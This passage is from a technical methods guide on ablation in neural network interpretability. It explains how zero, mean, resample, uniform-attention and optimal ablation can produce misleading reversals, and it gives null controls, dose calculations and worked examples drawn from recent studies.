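A block may still matter in combination with others even if ablating it alone does no more damage than a size-matched perturbation. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each block alone. Size-matched perturbations of the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network to preserve the alignment between blocks.

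The null can also be more destructive than the ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation lowered the score by 1.4 points and the null lowered it by 10.1. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally hold small ones, so the null may create off-distribution activations of its own. A single shuffle can also give a misleading estimate. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

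### Using the null on a reversed effect

Every single-block ablation in Kousar and Zia's main comparison lowered accuracy, so applying their null to a reversal extends their study. The procedure would be the same. The researcher records the perturbation that the ablation adds (−x for zero ablation), shuffles it in at least ten ways, and measures the signed effect of each shuffled version with the score that showed the reversal.

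Suppose an ablation raises the logit difference from +2 to +3.5, an effect of −1.5. The shuffled versions could give several results:

| Average effect of the null | Content effect | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | −0.1 | Almost any disturbance of this size raises the score |
| +0.1 | −1.6 | The increase depends on what the ablation removed |
| +4 | −5.5 | The null does serious damage of its own, so C overstates the contrast |

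The last two rows both have a strongly negative content effect, so it is important to report the effect of the null as well as C. Similarly, if the shuffled perturbations also push the output past the neutral point, the inversion is only weak evidence about this component.

A single attention head in GPT-2 small can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and shuffling the 768 channels will usually move the perturbation outside that subspace. Shuffling the head's 64 numbers before the projection avoids this but can change the size of the perturbation that reaches the residual stream, so the researcher would have to rescale it.

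Kousar and Zia's log-probability results come close to this use. For the attention block whose ablation raised the log-probability of the correct class, that log-probability was 0.066 nats higher under the real ablation than under the shuffled null, and 0.044 nats higher than under the sign-flip null. Part of the increase therefore depended on the block's content, but it was an increase in confidence, not in the ability to rank the classes.

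*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used related controls on a language model, Minerva-7B. On 25 prompts where the model seemed to know the right answer, removing the internal direction for a false answer corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse. Removing the direction for the true answer changed 12 outputs and corrected none. The paper presents this as proof that the corrections did not come from a larger disturbance, but this control was unlikely to produce the true answer because it removed the direction for it. The paper's other controls, which removed a random direction of equal size or the direction for an unrelated word, are fairer comparisons.

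Even a clear content effect doesn't rule out that the replacement put the network in an unnatural state. The null can show that a reversal isn't a response to just any disturbance, but Kousar and Zia acknowledge that their null controls for size and place, not direction. If later layers happen to be very sensitive to the direction of the real perturbation, that sensitivity will count as content.

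### Did the model fall back on a default answer?

Many models favor one answer when they have little evidence. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias toward "No" on yes/no questions in all the language models it tested. If an ablation weakens the evidence for both answers, this bias can look like a reversal on questions whose correct answer is "Yes".

For example, a model might judge statements true or false, with a score equal to the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false". True statements add 2 to the score, false statements subtract 2, and a constant lean toward "false" subtracts 1. The intact model scores +1 on true statements and −3 on false ones, so it gets both right. If general damage reduces the evidence to a quarter of its strength, the scores become −0.5 and −1.5. The model now gets every true statement wrong, although its evidence has only been weakened, not reversed.

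Comparing the two classes separates this case from others that look the same on true statements:

| Condition | True statements | False statements | Gap between classes | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +1 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Evidence weakened | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Constant push toward "false" | −1 | −5 | 4 | −3 |
| Evidence inverted | −2.5 | +0.5 | −3 | −1 |

Only the last row is an inversion of the model's judgment, and it is the only row where the gap becomes negative. Signal detection theory makes the same distinction between sensitivity, the ability to tell two cases apart, and criterion, the lean toward one answer. An internal intervention can change the criterion alone. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered models' activations and shifted their willingness to answer "Yes" without a significant change in sensitivity.

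In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ablated six heads in a classifier that detects attempts to hijack a language model through its prompt. The classifier then missed 257 attacks that it had previously caught, but correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the network contains redundant parts. A general shift toward "harmless" would produce the same pattern, and the average scores for each class could help distinguish these explanations.

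Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, worked out when a default answer is predictable. Suppose two matched inputs have scores of opposite sign. If an ablation removes everything that distinguishes them and doesn't shift their average, both end up at the midpoint of their original scores. The model then gives both the same answer, so exactly one is wrong. In the example above, the midpoint is −1 and the answer is "false".

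Trained networks follow this rule only loosely. Khemais edited the weights of small transformers that looked up a value in a list, using a key that they had to read either literally or after translating it. Both kinds of input ended up on the side predicted by the midpoint in 44.5 percent of cases. In one network, ablating a single head made the model use the translated reading on 93 percent of the literal inputs. Ablating that head together with the MLP in the same layer instead made the model read the key literally on 97.7 percent of the inputs that needed translation. Each time, the model was at least 96 percent correct on the other kind of input. An experimenter who tested only one kind of input could have reported an inversion or no effect, depending on how much the ablation removed.

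Measuring the default in the ablated model is therefore better than inferring it from the intact one. This can be done by keeping the instructions and replacing the statement with meaningless text, a technique that *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes in its review of work on answer bias. The instructions have to stay the same because *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the default depends on both the model and the prompt.

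Another option is to compare two conditions that share any general preference for some answer, so that the preference cancels out. Kadir and Sonntag showed a model four pictures in a grid and blocked a set of heads from attending to the picture with the answer in one condition and to one of the other pictures in the second. For the head sets that the model relied on, the probability of the correct answer was 0.18 to 0.38 lower when the blocked picture had the answer.

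### Does the direction depend on the starting score?

An ablation can also move scores toward a middle value, raising low ones and lowering high ones. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, found this in an experiment where a language model repeatedly rewrote the tokens in a closed ring. The score was how often a change to one token spread instead of dying out.

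In the fully trained model, ablating early attention layers lowered this score from 0.977 to 0.181, and also ablating any one of five other layers raised it. At an earlier point in training, the score after the first ablation was 0.581, and two of those five layers moved it in opposite directions, one down to 0.397 and the other up to 0.781. The increases in the fully trained model suggested that removing more of the network makes the changes spread more easily, but the drop to 0.397 doesn't fit that explanation.

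Vera Zúñiga compared the scores before and after the additional ablation at five points in training. The fitted lines for the two layers had slopes of 0.568 and 0.724. A slope of 1 would mean the ablation changed every score by the same amount, and a slope of 0 would mean it always produced the same final score. Slopes in between mean the ablation moved the score part of the way toward a middle value. With a slope of 0.5 and a middle value of 0.6, for example, a score of 0.2 rises to 0.4, while a score of 0.9 falls to 0.75.

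The evidence covers only two layers and one unusual score, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. It does show that whether ablating a component raises or lowers a score may depend on the starting score. Testing this on another reversal requires only a plot of ablated scores against intact scores, across groups of inputs or models. The same plot could address the question of starting scores in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If ablation raises low scores and lowers high ones, calling the component a suppressor would be accurate only at low starting scores.

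## Working out where the replacement value lands

An ablation can reverse a behavior by changing a component's activation too much. Suppose a neuron signals "true" with a high activation and "false" with a lower one. Zero may be far below the level that signals "false", so setting the neuron to zero may push the model toward "false" instead of just removing the evidence for "true". A researcher can check this by recording the neuron's activations on ordinary inputs before ablating it.

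### The average and the variation

Park and colleagues split a head's output on an input x into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here μ is the average output over the reference distribution, and δ(x) is how far the output on this input departs from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

Suppose a neuron's activation a is 5 on every true statement and 3 on every false one. With equally many of each, the mean μ is 4, and the deviation δ = a − μ is +1 on true statements and −1 on false ones. Let the margin, the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false", be 2(a − 4). The neuron then contributes 2a, and the rest of the network contributes a constant −8, which cancels the neuron's average contribution.

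| Replacement value | Margin on true statements | Margin on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | +2 | −2 |
| Zero | −8 | −8 |
| The mean, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The value from the opposite class | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation removes the average of 4 but leaves the −8 that balanced it. The logit difference in favor of the correct answer inverts from +2 to −8 on true statements and unexpectedly rises from +2 to +8 on false ones. Averaged over both classes, it falls from +2 to 0, which looks like a clean erasure.

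Only the replacement value in the last row of the table inverts the neuron's evidence. A zeroed neuron has the same activation on every statement, so it can't favor the right answer or the wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues generalize this point. If later components respond linearly, using the same replacement value for both classes can remove the difference a component makes between them and push both toward one answer, but it can't reverse the difference. If the gap between the classes turns negative after zero or mean ablation, the reversed evidence must come from other components or from a nonlinear response.

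Park and colleagues chose zero ablation because their mathematics problems varied too much in length and content to give a meaningful average. In a pilot test, mean ablation of either five reasoning heads or five heads tied to the base model lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from roughly 60 to roughly 50. They treat a large drop under zero ablation as evidence that the model needs the heads, not as an estimate of what the heads normally contribute. The increases they found need the same caution, because zeroing also removed each head's average output.

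### Measuring the dose

Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value on a common scale. They take an input x and a matched partner x′ from the opposite class, such as two statements that differ only in the fact they assert, and record the component's activation on each. The midpoint m and the contrast Δ are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

The dose λ is a position on the line through the two activations. It is +1 at the component's normal activation a(x), 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's activation a(x′). Since a(x) is half a contrast away from the midpoint, the activation at dose λ is

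$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Setting this equal to a replacement value v and solving for λ gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

In the example, m is 4. For a true statement, Δ is 3 − 5 = −2, so zero ablation has a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4. For a false statement, Δ is +2, so the dose is +4. For both classes, replacing with the mean gives a dose of 0, and replacing with the opposite class's value gives a dose of −1.

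| Dose | What happens to the component's signal |
|---|---|
| Above +1 | It becomes stronger than normal |
| Between 0 and +1 | It becomes weaker |
| 0 | It disappears |
| Between −1 and 0 | It inverts, at less than normal strength |
| −1 | It becomes the partner's signal |
| Below −1 | It inverts, at more than normal strength |

The model's answer may stay the same when one component's signal reverses, because other components contribute too. How far the answer moves depends on both the size of the change in that signal and the component's share of the evidence.

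The formula applies directly to a single neuron because its activation is one number. A head's output is a vector, and zero usually lies off the line that connects the outputs for x and x′. Projecting onto that line still gives a dose, λ = 2(m − v)·Δ/|Δ|², but ignores whatever the ablation changed in other directions. The formula also needs two opposite classes, so it has no obvious equivalent for Park and colleagues' mathematics problems, which have no matched partner with the opposite answer.

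### Where zero, mean and resample ablation landed

Ahmad and colleagues calculated doses for the neurons that carry the true/false verdict in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Llama has one such neuron, and the others have two each. The team used 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model, all of which the intact model judged correctly.

| Replacement value | Formula for the dose | Where it landed |
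|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2m/Δ | A different dose for each pair, and neutral only where the midpoint was zero, which is rare for specialized neurons |
| Mean ā of a balanced reference set | 2(m − ā)/Δ | Near 0 on average, but up to 5.1 away from it on individual pairs |
| Activation from a random statement in a balanced set | 2(m − v)/Δ | Near +1 or −1, depending on the class drawn, with a variance of 1.35 to 2.48 across the neurons |

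None of these methods lets the experimenter choose the dose.

Mean ablation is neutral on average only if the reference set is balanced. If a fraction q of the set belongs to the same class as the input, the average dose is 2q − 1. In the example, a reference set with 80 percent true statements has a mean of 4.6. True statements then get an average dose of +0.6 and keep more than half of their signal, while false statements get −0.6, which inverts their signal. A researcher could report an inversion on false statements that would disappear with a balanced set.

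Even with a balanced set, individual pairs can get extreme doses because the formula divides by the contrast, which is small when the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4.8 on a true statement and 4.6 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4.7 and the contrast is −0.2, so replacing the 4.8 with the overall mean of 4 gives a dose of −7. Yet the replacement moved the activation by only 0.8, to a value well within its usual range, and changed the margin by 1.6. For such pairs, it is better to report the displacement and contrast alongside the dose, since a large dose by itself doesn't show that the activation was abnormal or that its effect was large.

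In this task, resample ablation is about equally likely to draw a donor from either class. A donor from the same class leaves the neuron's signal roughly unchanged (a dose near +1), and one from the opposite class reverses it (a dose near −1). If the doses were exactly +1 and −1, equally often, their variance would be 1, and differences within each class add to that. Their average would be 0, so the mean result over many draws can look like erasure even if no single run erased anything. Plotting the individual runs would show two groups.

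Drawing donors from general text changes the average dose to 2(m − b)/Δ, where b is the neuron's average activation on that text. Many neurons barely activate on unrelated text. When b is close to zero, resampling acts like zero ablation with added noise and can overshoot in the same way, even though every replacement value is a real activation.

### How uniform attention can inject a signal

Uniform-attention ablation replaces the head's output with the plain average of its value vectors on the current input. The replacement varies from input to input, and it can be much larger than the head's normal output.

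A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can bring its output close to zero by attending to a token whose value is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and in language models it is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker that begins the text. The marker's value is the smallest in the sequence, and the apostrophe's is the largest.

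*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) discusses a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. It also proves that a one-layer attention model needs a sink to solve a task in which it must stay inactive until a trigger appears. The proof depends on the softmax, since a model with a different attention function can solve the task without a sink. The pattern is common in trained models, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence of small sink values in Llama, OLMo, and older text and image models. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), a small transformer's attention to the first token kept growing during training while that token's value shrank, even after the model's errors had nearly vanished.

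*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows how the first token acts as a gate. If A₀ is the attention to the first token and that token's value is about zero, then

$$\text{output} \approx (1 - A_0) \times \text{(weighted average of the other tokens' values)}$$

When 95 percent of the attention is on the first token, the gate is 5 percent open. Uniform attention over n tokens puts 1/n of the attention on the first token (A₀ = 1/n), so the gate is 90 percent open for ten tokens and 99.9 percent open for a thousand.

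Suppose the text has ten tokens, and the values of the last nine would move the logit difference by −4 on average. The head normally gives the first token 95 percent of its attention and spreads the rest evenly. With the head intact, the logit difference is +2.

| Condition | Head's contribution | Logit difference | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.2 | +2 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +2.2 | −0.2 |
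| Uniform attention | −3.6 | −1.4 | +3.4 |

Uniform attention inverts the answer because it makes the head's output 18 times larger. In the intact model, the head works very slightly against the correct answer. The positive effect would wrongly suggest that the head was important for producing the correct answer.

The injected signal isn't always this large. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average length of the values it combines. It can be much shorter if those values point in different directions and partly cancel. Uniform attention is most likely to inject a strong signal when the values of many tokens share a direction.

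*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing heads with high average attention to the first token had very little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. If removing such a head does almost nothing but flattening its attention has a large effect, the flattening probably introduced that effect.

High attention to the first token doesn't prove that a head is inactive. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports head-by-head ablations in models that process sound and video as well as text. Ablating heads with similarly high sink scores changed performance in opposite directions. The sink tokens' values were much smaller than other tokens' overall, but not in every dimension, so they may still carry information. According to *A Unifying View of Attention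 Sinks* (2026), a head that gives all its attention to one token has no effect only if that token's value is zero. Measuring the length of the head's output before and after the ablation is therefore safer than inferring activity from its attention pattern.

The same measurement would help with the parenthesis classifiers. Li and colleagues identified sign-matching heads by comparing attention among the parentheses, which doesn't show how much attention the heads gave to the special token at the start. If they gave it most of their attention, uniform attention would have amplified their output. Amplification is less likely to explain the whole result, though, because the scores still moved in the same directions when the test was repeated with the mean attention pattern, which keeps a head's usual share of attention on the start token.

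Mean-pattern ablation can also open the gate, but usually by less. Suppose a head gives the first token 95 percent of its attention on nine-tenths of inputs and 5 percent on the rest. Its average pattern leaves the gate 14 percent open on every input. That is nearly three times the normal amount when the head is resting and about a seventh of the normal amount when it is active.

### When the average is not a normal value

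A dose of 0 removes the difference between two classes, but it may place the activation at a midpoint that the network never produces, such as the empty space between two clusters. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the individual numbers in heads' outputs before the projection. Most had distributions centered near zero, which helps explain why zero and mean ablation often agree. A minority did not, including one in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, whose distribution had two peaks, both away from zero.

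An unfamiliar midpoint matters because later parts of the network are nonlinear. In each of Ahmad and colleagues' four models, an MLP neuron reads two quantities from the residual stream, passes one through a smooth gating function, and multiplies the result by the other. Suppose an earlier head writes either (3, 0) or (0, 3), and a later neuron gates the first number and multiplies the result by the second. The product is 0 in both cases, but it is about 1.8 for the head's mean output, (1.5, 1.5). Mean ablation therefore activates a neuron that outputs 0 on both kinds of normal input, and this new output could push the answer in either direction.

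Pochinkov and colleagues tried replacing each number with its most common value instead of its mean. When they ablated a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with the most common value, 49.7 with the mean and 48.0 with zero. The ranking reversed in RoBERTa with 90 percent ablated, where accuracy was 6.4 percent with the most common value, 10.5 with the mean and 11.2 with zero.

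Using real activations was also risky. Resampling them from other inputs left Mistral with 17.9 to 27.0 percent accuracy, although those inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. These experiments measured the total damage from ablating many numbers at once, so they don't show how often the choice of value reverses a single component's effect. Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage, partly to avoid spoofing the model with misleading information.

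Normalization is another source of nonlinearity. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a large output shrinks the stream by 20 percent, normalization makes the remaining contributions 25 percent larger than they were before the removal. A logit difference of +2 from the other components becomes +2.5, an increase that has nothing to do with suppression. This final rescaling can't cause an inversion by itself because it multiplies every logit difference by the same positive number.

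Adding a multiple k of a fixed direction w to a stream h changes its squared length by 2k(h·w) + k²|w|², so the stream's size does not change in proportion to k. The first term dominates for small changes and can be negative, but the second dominates for large ones and makes the stream grow. In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues audited, moving the verdict neurons to a dose of −1 changed the final rescaling by at most 8 percent, and doses down to −7 changed it by at most 16 percent. They warn that these figures don't apply to deletion, which is more likely to shrink the stream. For zero ablation, they recommend a control that holds the scaling factor at its value from the intact run.

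### Moving the component gradually

A simple way to detect overshooting is to move the component toward the replacement value in steps. If a is its normal activation and v the replacement, the researcher sets it to

$$a_t = (1 - t)\,a + t\,v$$

for several values of t between 0 and 1, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and plots the score. For uniform attention, the same formula can mix the normal pattern with the uniform one, since the mixed weights still add up to 1.

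In the true/false neuron example, the replacement value v is zero, and the score is again the logit difference in favor of the correct answer.

| t | Activation on true statements | Dose | Score | Activation on false statements | Dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +1 | +2 | 3 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 2.7 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1.8 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
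| 1 | 0 | −4 | −8 | 0 | +4 | +8 |

On true statements, the score falls from the first step, so the neuron supports the correct answer. The inversion begins after t = 0.2, once the activation has passed the midpoint. Most of the final −8 comes from activations below the neuron's normal range.

If an unexpected increase in the score reflects how the network behaves near its normal state, the score should already rise at small steps. If it falls at first and rises only near t = 1, the full ablation has reached a region where the network responds differently, so the increase is weak evidence about the component's normal role. The same is true if the score stays flat and then jumps.

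A score that rises from the first step is not enough to show that the component opposes the behavior. On false statements in the table, the score rises immediately even though the neuron provides evidence for the correct answer. The neuron signals "false" with a low activation, so moving the activation toward zero strengthens that signal, while a step toward the midpoint would lower the score. The gradual test shows whether the response changes direction along a chosen path, but the dose is needed to tell whether that path weakens or strengthens the signal.

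At step t, the dose is 1 + t(λ(v) − 1), so a researcher can plot the score against the dose. Ahmad and colleagues did this by moving the verdict neurons toward and then past their values on the matched partner. Each number below is the sum of the scores on a true statement and its false partner.

| Dose | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 7.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 |
| −1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
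| −3 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| −5 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −15.8 |
| −7 | −12.3 | −7.1 | −23.4 |

Swapping in the opposite class's values removed slightly more than half of the total and left the average answer correct on both classes. The answers did not invert until the dose was between −1 and −3, beyond the values that the neurons take on either statement. The full curve supports the conclusion that these neurons carry about half of the verdict and other components carry the rest, whereas a test at −5 alone would have shown only a dramatic inversion.

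The curves also bend. In Gemma, moving from −1 to −3 lowered the total by 6.7, but going from −5 to −7 lowered it by only 1.5. Ahmad and colleagues treat the curves as straight only between +1 and −1, partly because most later components' contributions level off beyond that range. Even within that range, one attention head's response curve in GPT-2 small changed direction, so testing several small steps is worthwhile.

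Park and colleagues' results show why the choice of score matters here. They found a set of heads that Qwen3-8B uses only when its step-by-step reasoning mode is off, then either halved the heads' outputs or set them to zero.

| Benchmark | Intact | Halved | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 67.4 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.9 | 51.0 | 49.4 |
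| MATH | 81.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 |

On AIME 2024, halving the outputs lowered the score and removing them raised it. This is only weak evidence of a nonlinear response, because the exam has just 30 problems and the changes amount to a loss of three problems and a gain of two. On each of the other four benchmarks, both interventions moved the score in the same direction.

Another check is to change the component's output in the opposite direction too. If the response is smooth and roughly linear near the normal activation, increasing the output and decreasing it should move the score in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Park and colleagues multiplied the outputs of one group of heads by 1.3 and, separately, by 0.5. The MATH score rose from 56 to 60 in the first case and to 63 in the second. This could reflect noise, a curved response or steps too large to show the slope near the normal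 activation. A continuous score such as the logit difference, measured on the same inputs at each step, allows much smaller steps that can show which way the curve initially goes.

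## Repeating the ablation with other replacement values

A reversal that passes the earlier checks may still depend on the replacement value. To test this, the researcher repeats the ablation with other values, using the same component, token positions, inputs and scoring method. Zero, mean and resample ablation take little compute. Optimal ablation, which searches for the least disruptive constant, takes longer because it involves training, but it is worth adding when the researcher is testing only a few components.

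Saving the score of every input under every method, not just the averages, lets the researcher compare two methods input by input and look at each class of answers separately.

### Reference inputs, positions and draws

What mean and resample ablation remove depends on the choice of reference distribution.

| Reference inputs | What the average still contains | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
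| The test inputs themselves | Everything the test inputs share, including signs of the behavior if all of them show it | Differences between test inputs |
| Matched inputs without the behavior | The format and most of the vocabulary | Whatever sets the behavior's inputs apart |
| General text | Output that is constant across most text | The signs of the behavior and also the prompt format |

Li and Janson describe two matched reference sets. For sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk, the matched sentences use random names with no repeats, so no answer is correct. For prompts that call for a year later than 1812, the matched prompts use a first year ending in 01, so every numerical completion is equally valid.

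The result of mean ablation also depends on which positions are averaged. Suppose a head writes 8 at the last of ten tokens and 0 at the other nine, on every input. Its average over all positions is 0.8, so inserting that value removes nine-tenths of what the head wrote at the last token. Averaging each position separately gives 8 at the last token, so inserting that value removes nothing. Both procedures can be reported as "mean ablation", so two researchers could use the same term for this head and get opposite impressions of it.

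Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, averaged separately at each position, over all the reference inputs long enough to include it. For tokens beyond the longest reference input, they used the average over all positions. Averaging by position works best when the prompts follow a template, so that the twelfth token plays the same role in each. With freer text, it makes more sense to align the inputs at a landmark such as the final token.

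With resample ablation, researchers must also choose how many donors to draw. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) averages the results of repeated resampling but does not give the number of repeats. The right number depends on the claim. For the neuron in the previous section that signals "true" with 5 and "false" with 3, resampling on a true statement gives a score of +2 or −2 with equal probability. The standard error of the average over n draws is 2/√n, which is 0.5 for 16 draws and 0.2 for 100. A claim about one statement therefore needs many draws. For an average over 500 statements, drawing a new donor for each statement reduces this error to about 0.09. If all 500 statements share one donor, the error from the choice of donor does not shrink as statements are added.

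### A feature that one head seemed to drive

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, clearly shows that ablation methods can give different results. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. This network rewrites the stream as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. It had about 16,000 features, of which 100 could be active at once. The researcher then looked for features involved in induction, which means predicting B when A reappears in a text where B followed A earlier.

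The test set was 2,000 artificial sequences of this form. The researcher scored features by how much more they activated on these sequences than on matched controls. In ordinary text, the top-scoring feature responded to the second occurrence of a recent word or phrase. The researcher then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time to find out which one drove this feature.

| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
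|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation alone, head 3 looked like the source of the feature, and the researcher had partly drafted a write-up saying so. Mean ablation of the same head did not lower the feature at all. The researcher concluded that the supposed circuit was not real, and that the earlier result arose because zero ablation put the network in a state it had never encountered in training.

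The arithmetic of averages offers another explanation. The replacement mean came from the same induction sequences that served as the test. Suppose the feature responds to the head's output a as b + w·a, where b is everything else that feeds it. Averaged over the test inputs, the two effects are

$$E_{\text{zero}} = w\cdot\mu_{\text{test}}, \qquad E_{\text{mean}} = w\cdot(\mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

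where μ is the head's average output on the test or reference inputs. When the two sets are the same, the second effect is zero however strongly the head drives the feature. For example, suppose the feature's average activation on induction sequences is 10, of which head 3 supplies 5.7, and that the head supplies only 0.2 on the controls.

| Replacement value | Average activation of the feature | Change |
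|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| Zero | 4.3 | −57% |
| Average over induction sequences | 10 | 0% |
| Average over controls | 4.5 | −55% |

Here head 3 is the main source of the feature, and mean ablation doesn't show this because every test sequence contains the repetition that the head responds to. Repeating the mean ablation with an average over the controls would distinguish this explanation from the researcher's.

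The linear account is probably incomplete. Ablating head 6 in the same layer lowered a second feature, linked to parallel phrasing, by about 30 percent under both methods. A purely linear response would not produce that drop under mean ablation. The account also assumes that the average came from the position where the feature was measured. The researcher's code inserts one average vector per head at every position but doesn't show which positions were averaged. If the average covered whole sequences and head 3 wrote its signal only at the last token, mean ablation should have removed most of the signal, and the +7 percent would count against the head after all.

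The researcher acknowledges that the experiment covered only one model, one layer, one autoencoder size and artificial sequences, and did not include resample ablation. The effect sizes come from a single run. Small changes under mean ablation could also mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that backup heads take over when one is missing. The researcher expected resampling to land between the other two methods, but if the response is linear, resampling from the same sequences would give the same average as mean ablation.

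### Searching for the least disruptive constant

Since neither zero nor the mean is reliably neutral, Li and Janson let the model's own predictions determine the replacement value. Their optimal ablation sets component A to the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_A(x,a),\, M(x))\big]$$

M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, and M_A(x, a) is its prediction when the component is fixed at a. L measures how far apart these predictions are, and the average is over the task's inputs. There is no formula for a*, so researchers usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

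No total ablation has a lower expected loss than replacing the component's output with the optimal constant, a*. Every total ablation inserts a value unrelated to the current input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might insert, and none of those is below the loss at a*. The optimal constant deletes just as much information about the input as zero does, so if zero ablation does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from deletion. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing, their term for inserting misleading information.

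They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences of the John and Mary type. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation with patching from matched inputs, which they consider the best earlier measure where suitable inputs exist.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with matched patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
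| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median attention head or MLP, zero ablation disturbed the predictions about nine times as much as the optimal constant did, and mean ablation three times as much. By this argument, most of the effect measured with zero and mean ablation came from the replacement value.

The choice of method also affected how well whole circuits compared with each other. A circuit is a subset of connections that researchers propose as an explanation of a behavior. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as a well-known hand-built circuit for this task was only 29 percent closer to the full model than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits that were 84 to 85 percent closer, which made the hand-built circuit look poor.

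All of these figures are distances from the intact model's predictions. A distance is never negative, so an ablation that strengthens the behavior and one that erases it both count as damage. The comparison therefore can't show how often two methods disagree about the direction of the effect. To test a reversal with optimal ablation, a researcher would find a* on one set of inputs and then measure the signed score on another.

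The set used for the search has to be balanced. For the true/false neuron, a balanced set gives an optimal constant of 4, the midpoint. A set of only true statements gives 5, the neuron's normal value on such statements, so the "ablation" changes nothing. The same would happen in the parenthesis experiment if the search used only the shifted strings, since the correct label for all of them is False and a constant could produce that label.

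Even with balanced inputs, the search favors constants that preserve the model's predictions, so a small effect is partly a result of the method. A reversal that persists under optimal ablation is therefore more informative than one that disappears. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen constant may bring in mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They also note that a component that always conveys strong, exact information may have no neutral value.

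Li and Subramani list the method among the alternatives to zero ablation but repeat their experiments only with mean ablation. The other 2025 and 2026 comparisons described below do not use it either.

Pochinkov and colleagues tried a constant that takes less compute, a neuron's most common value, in Mistral and RoBERTa. They call this method peak ablation, and they theorize that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing it responds to. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the three constants ranked in the same order in OPT 1.3B, another language model, as in Mistral. In an image classifier, the results for the three constants were within one point of each other, which is less than the variation between random selections of neurons. Because the method treats each neuron separately, setting all of a head's neurons to their most common values may still create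 a combination that the head never produces.

### Studies in which the methods agree

In other experiments, the results depended much less on the replacement value. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ablated the 1 percent of residual-stream units whose activation sizes differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In five models, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

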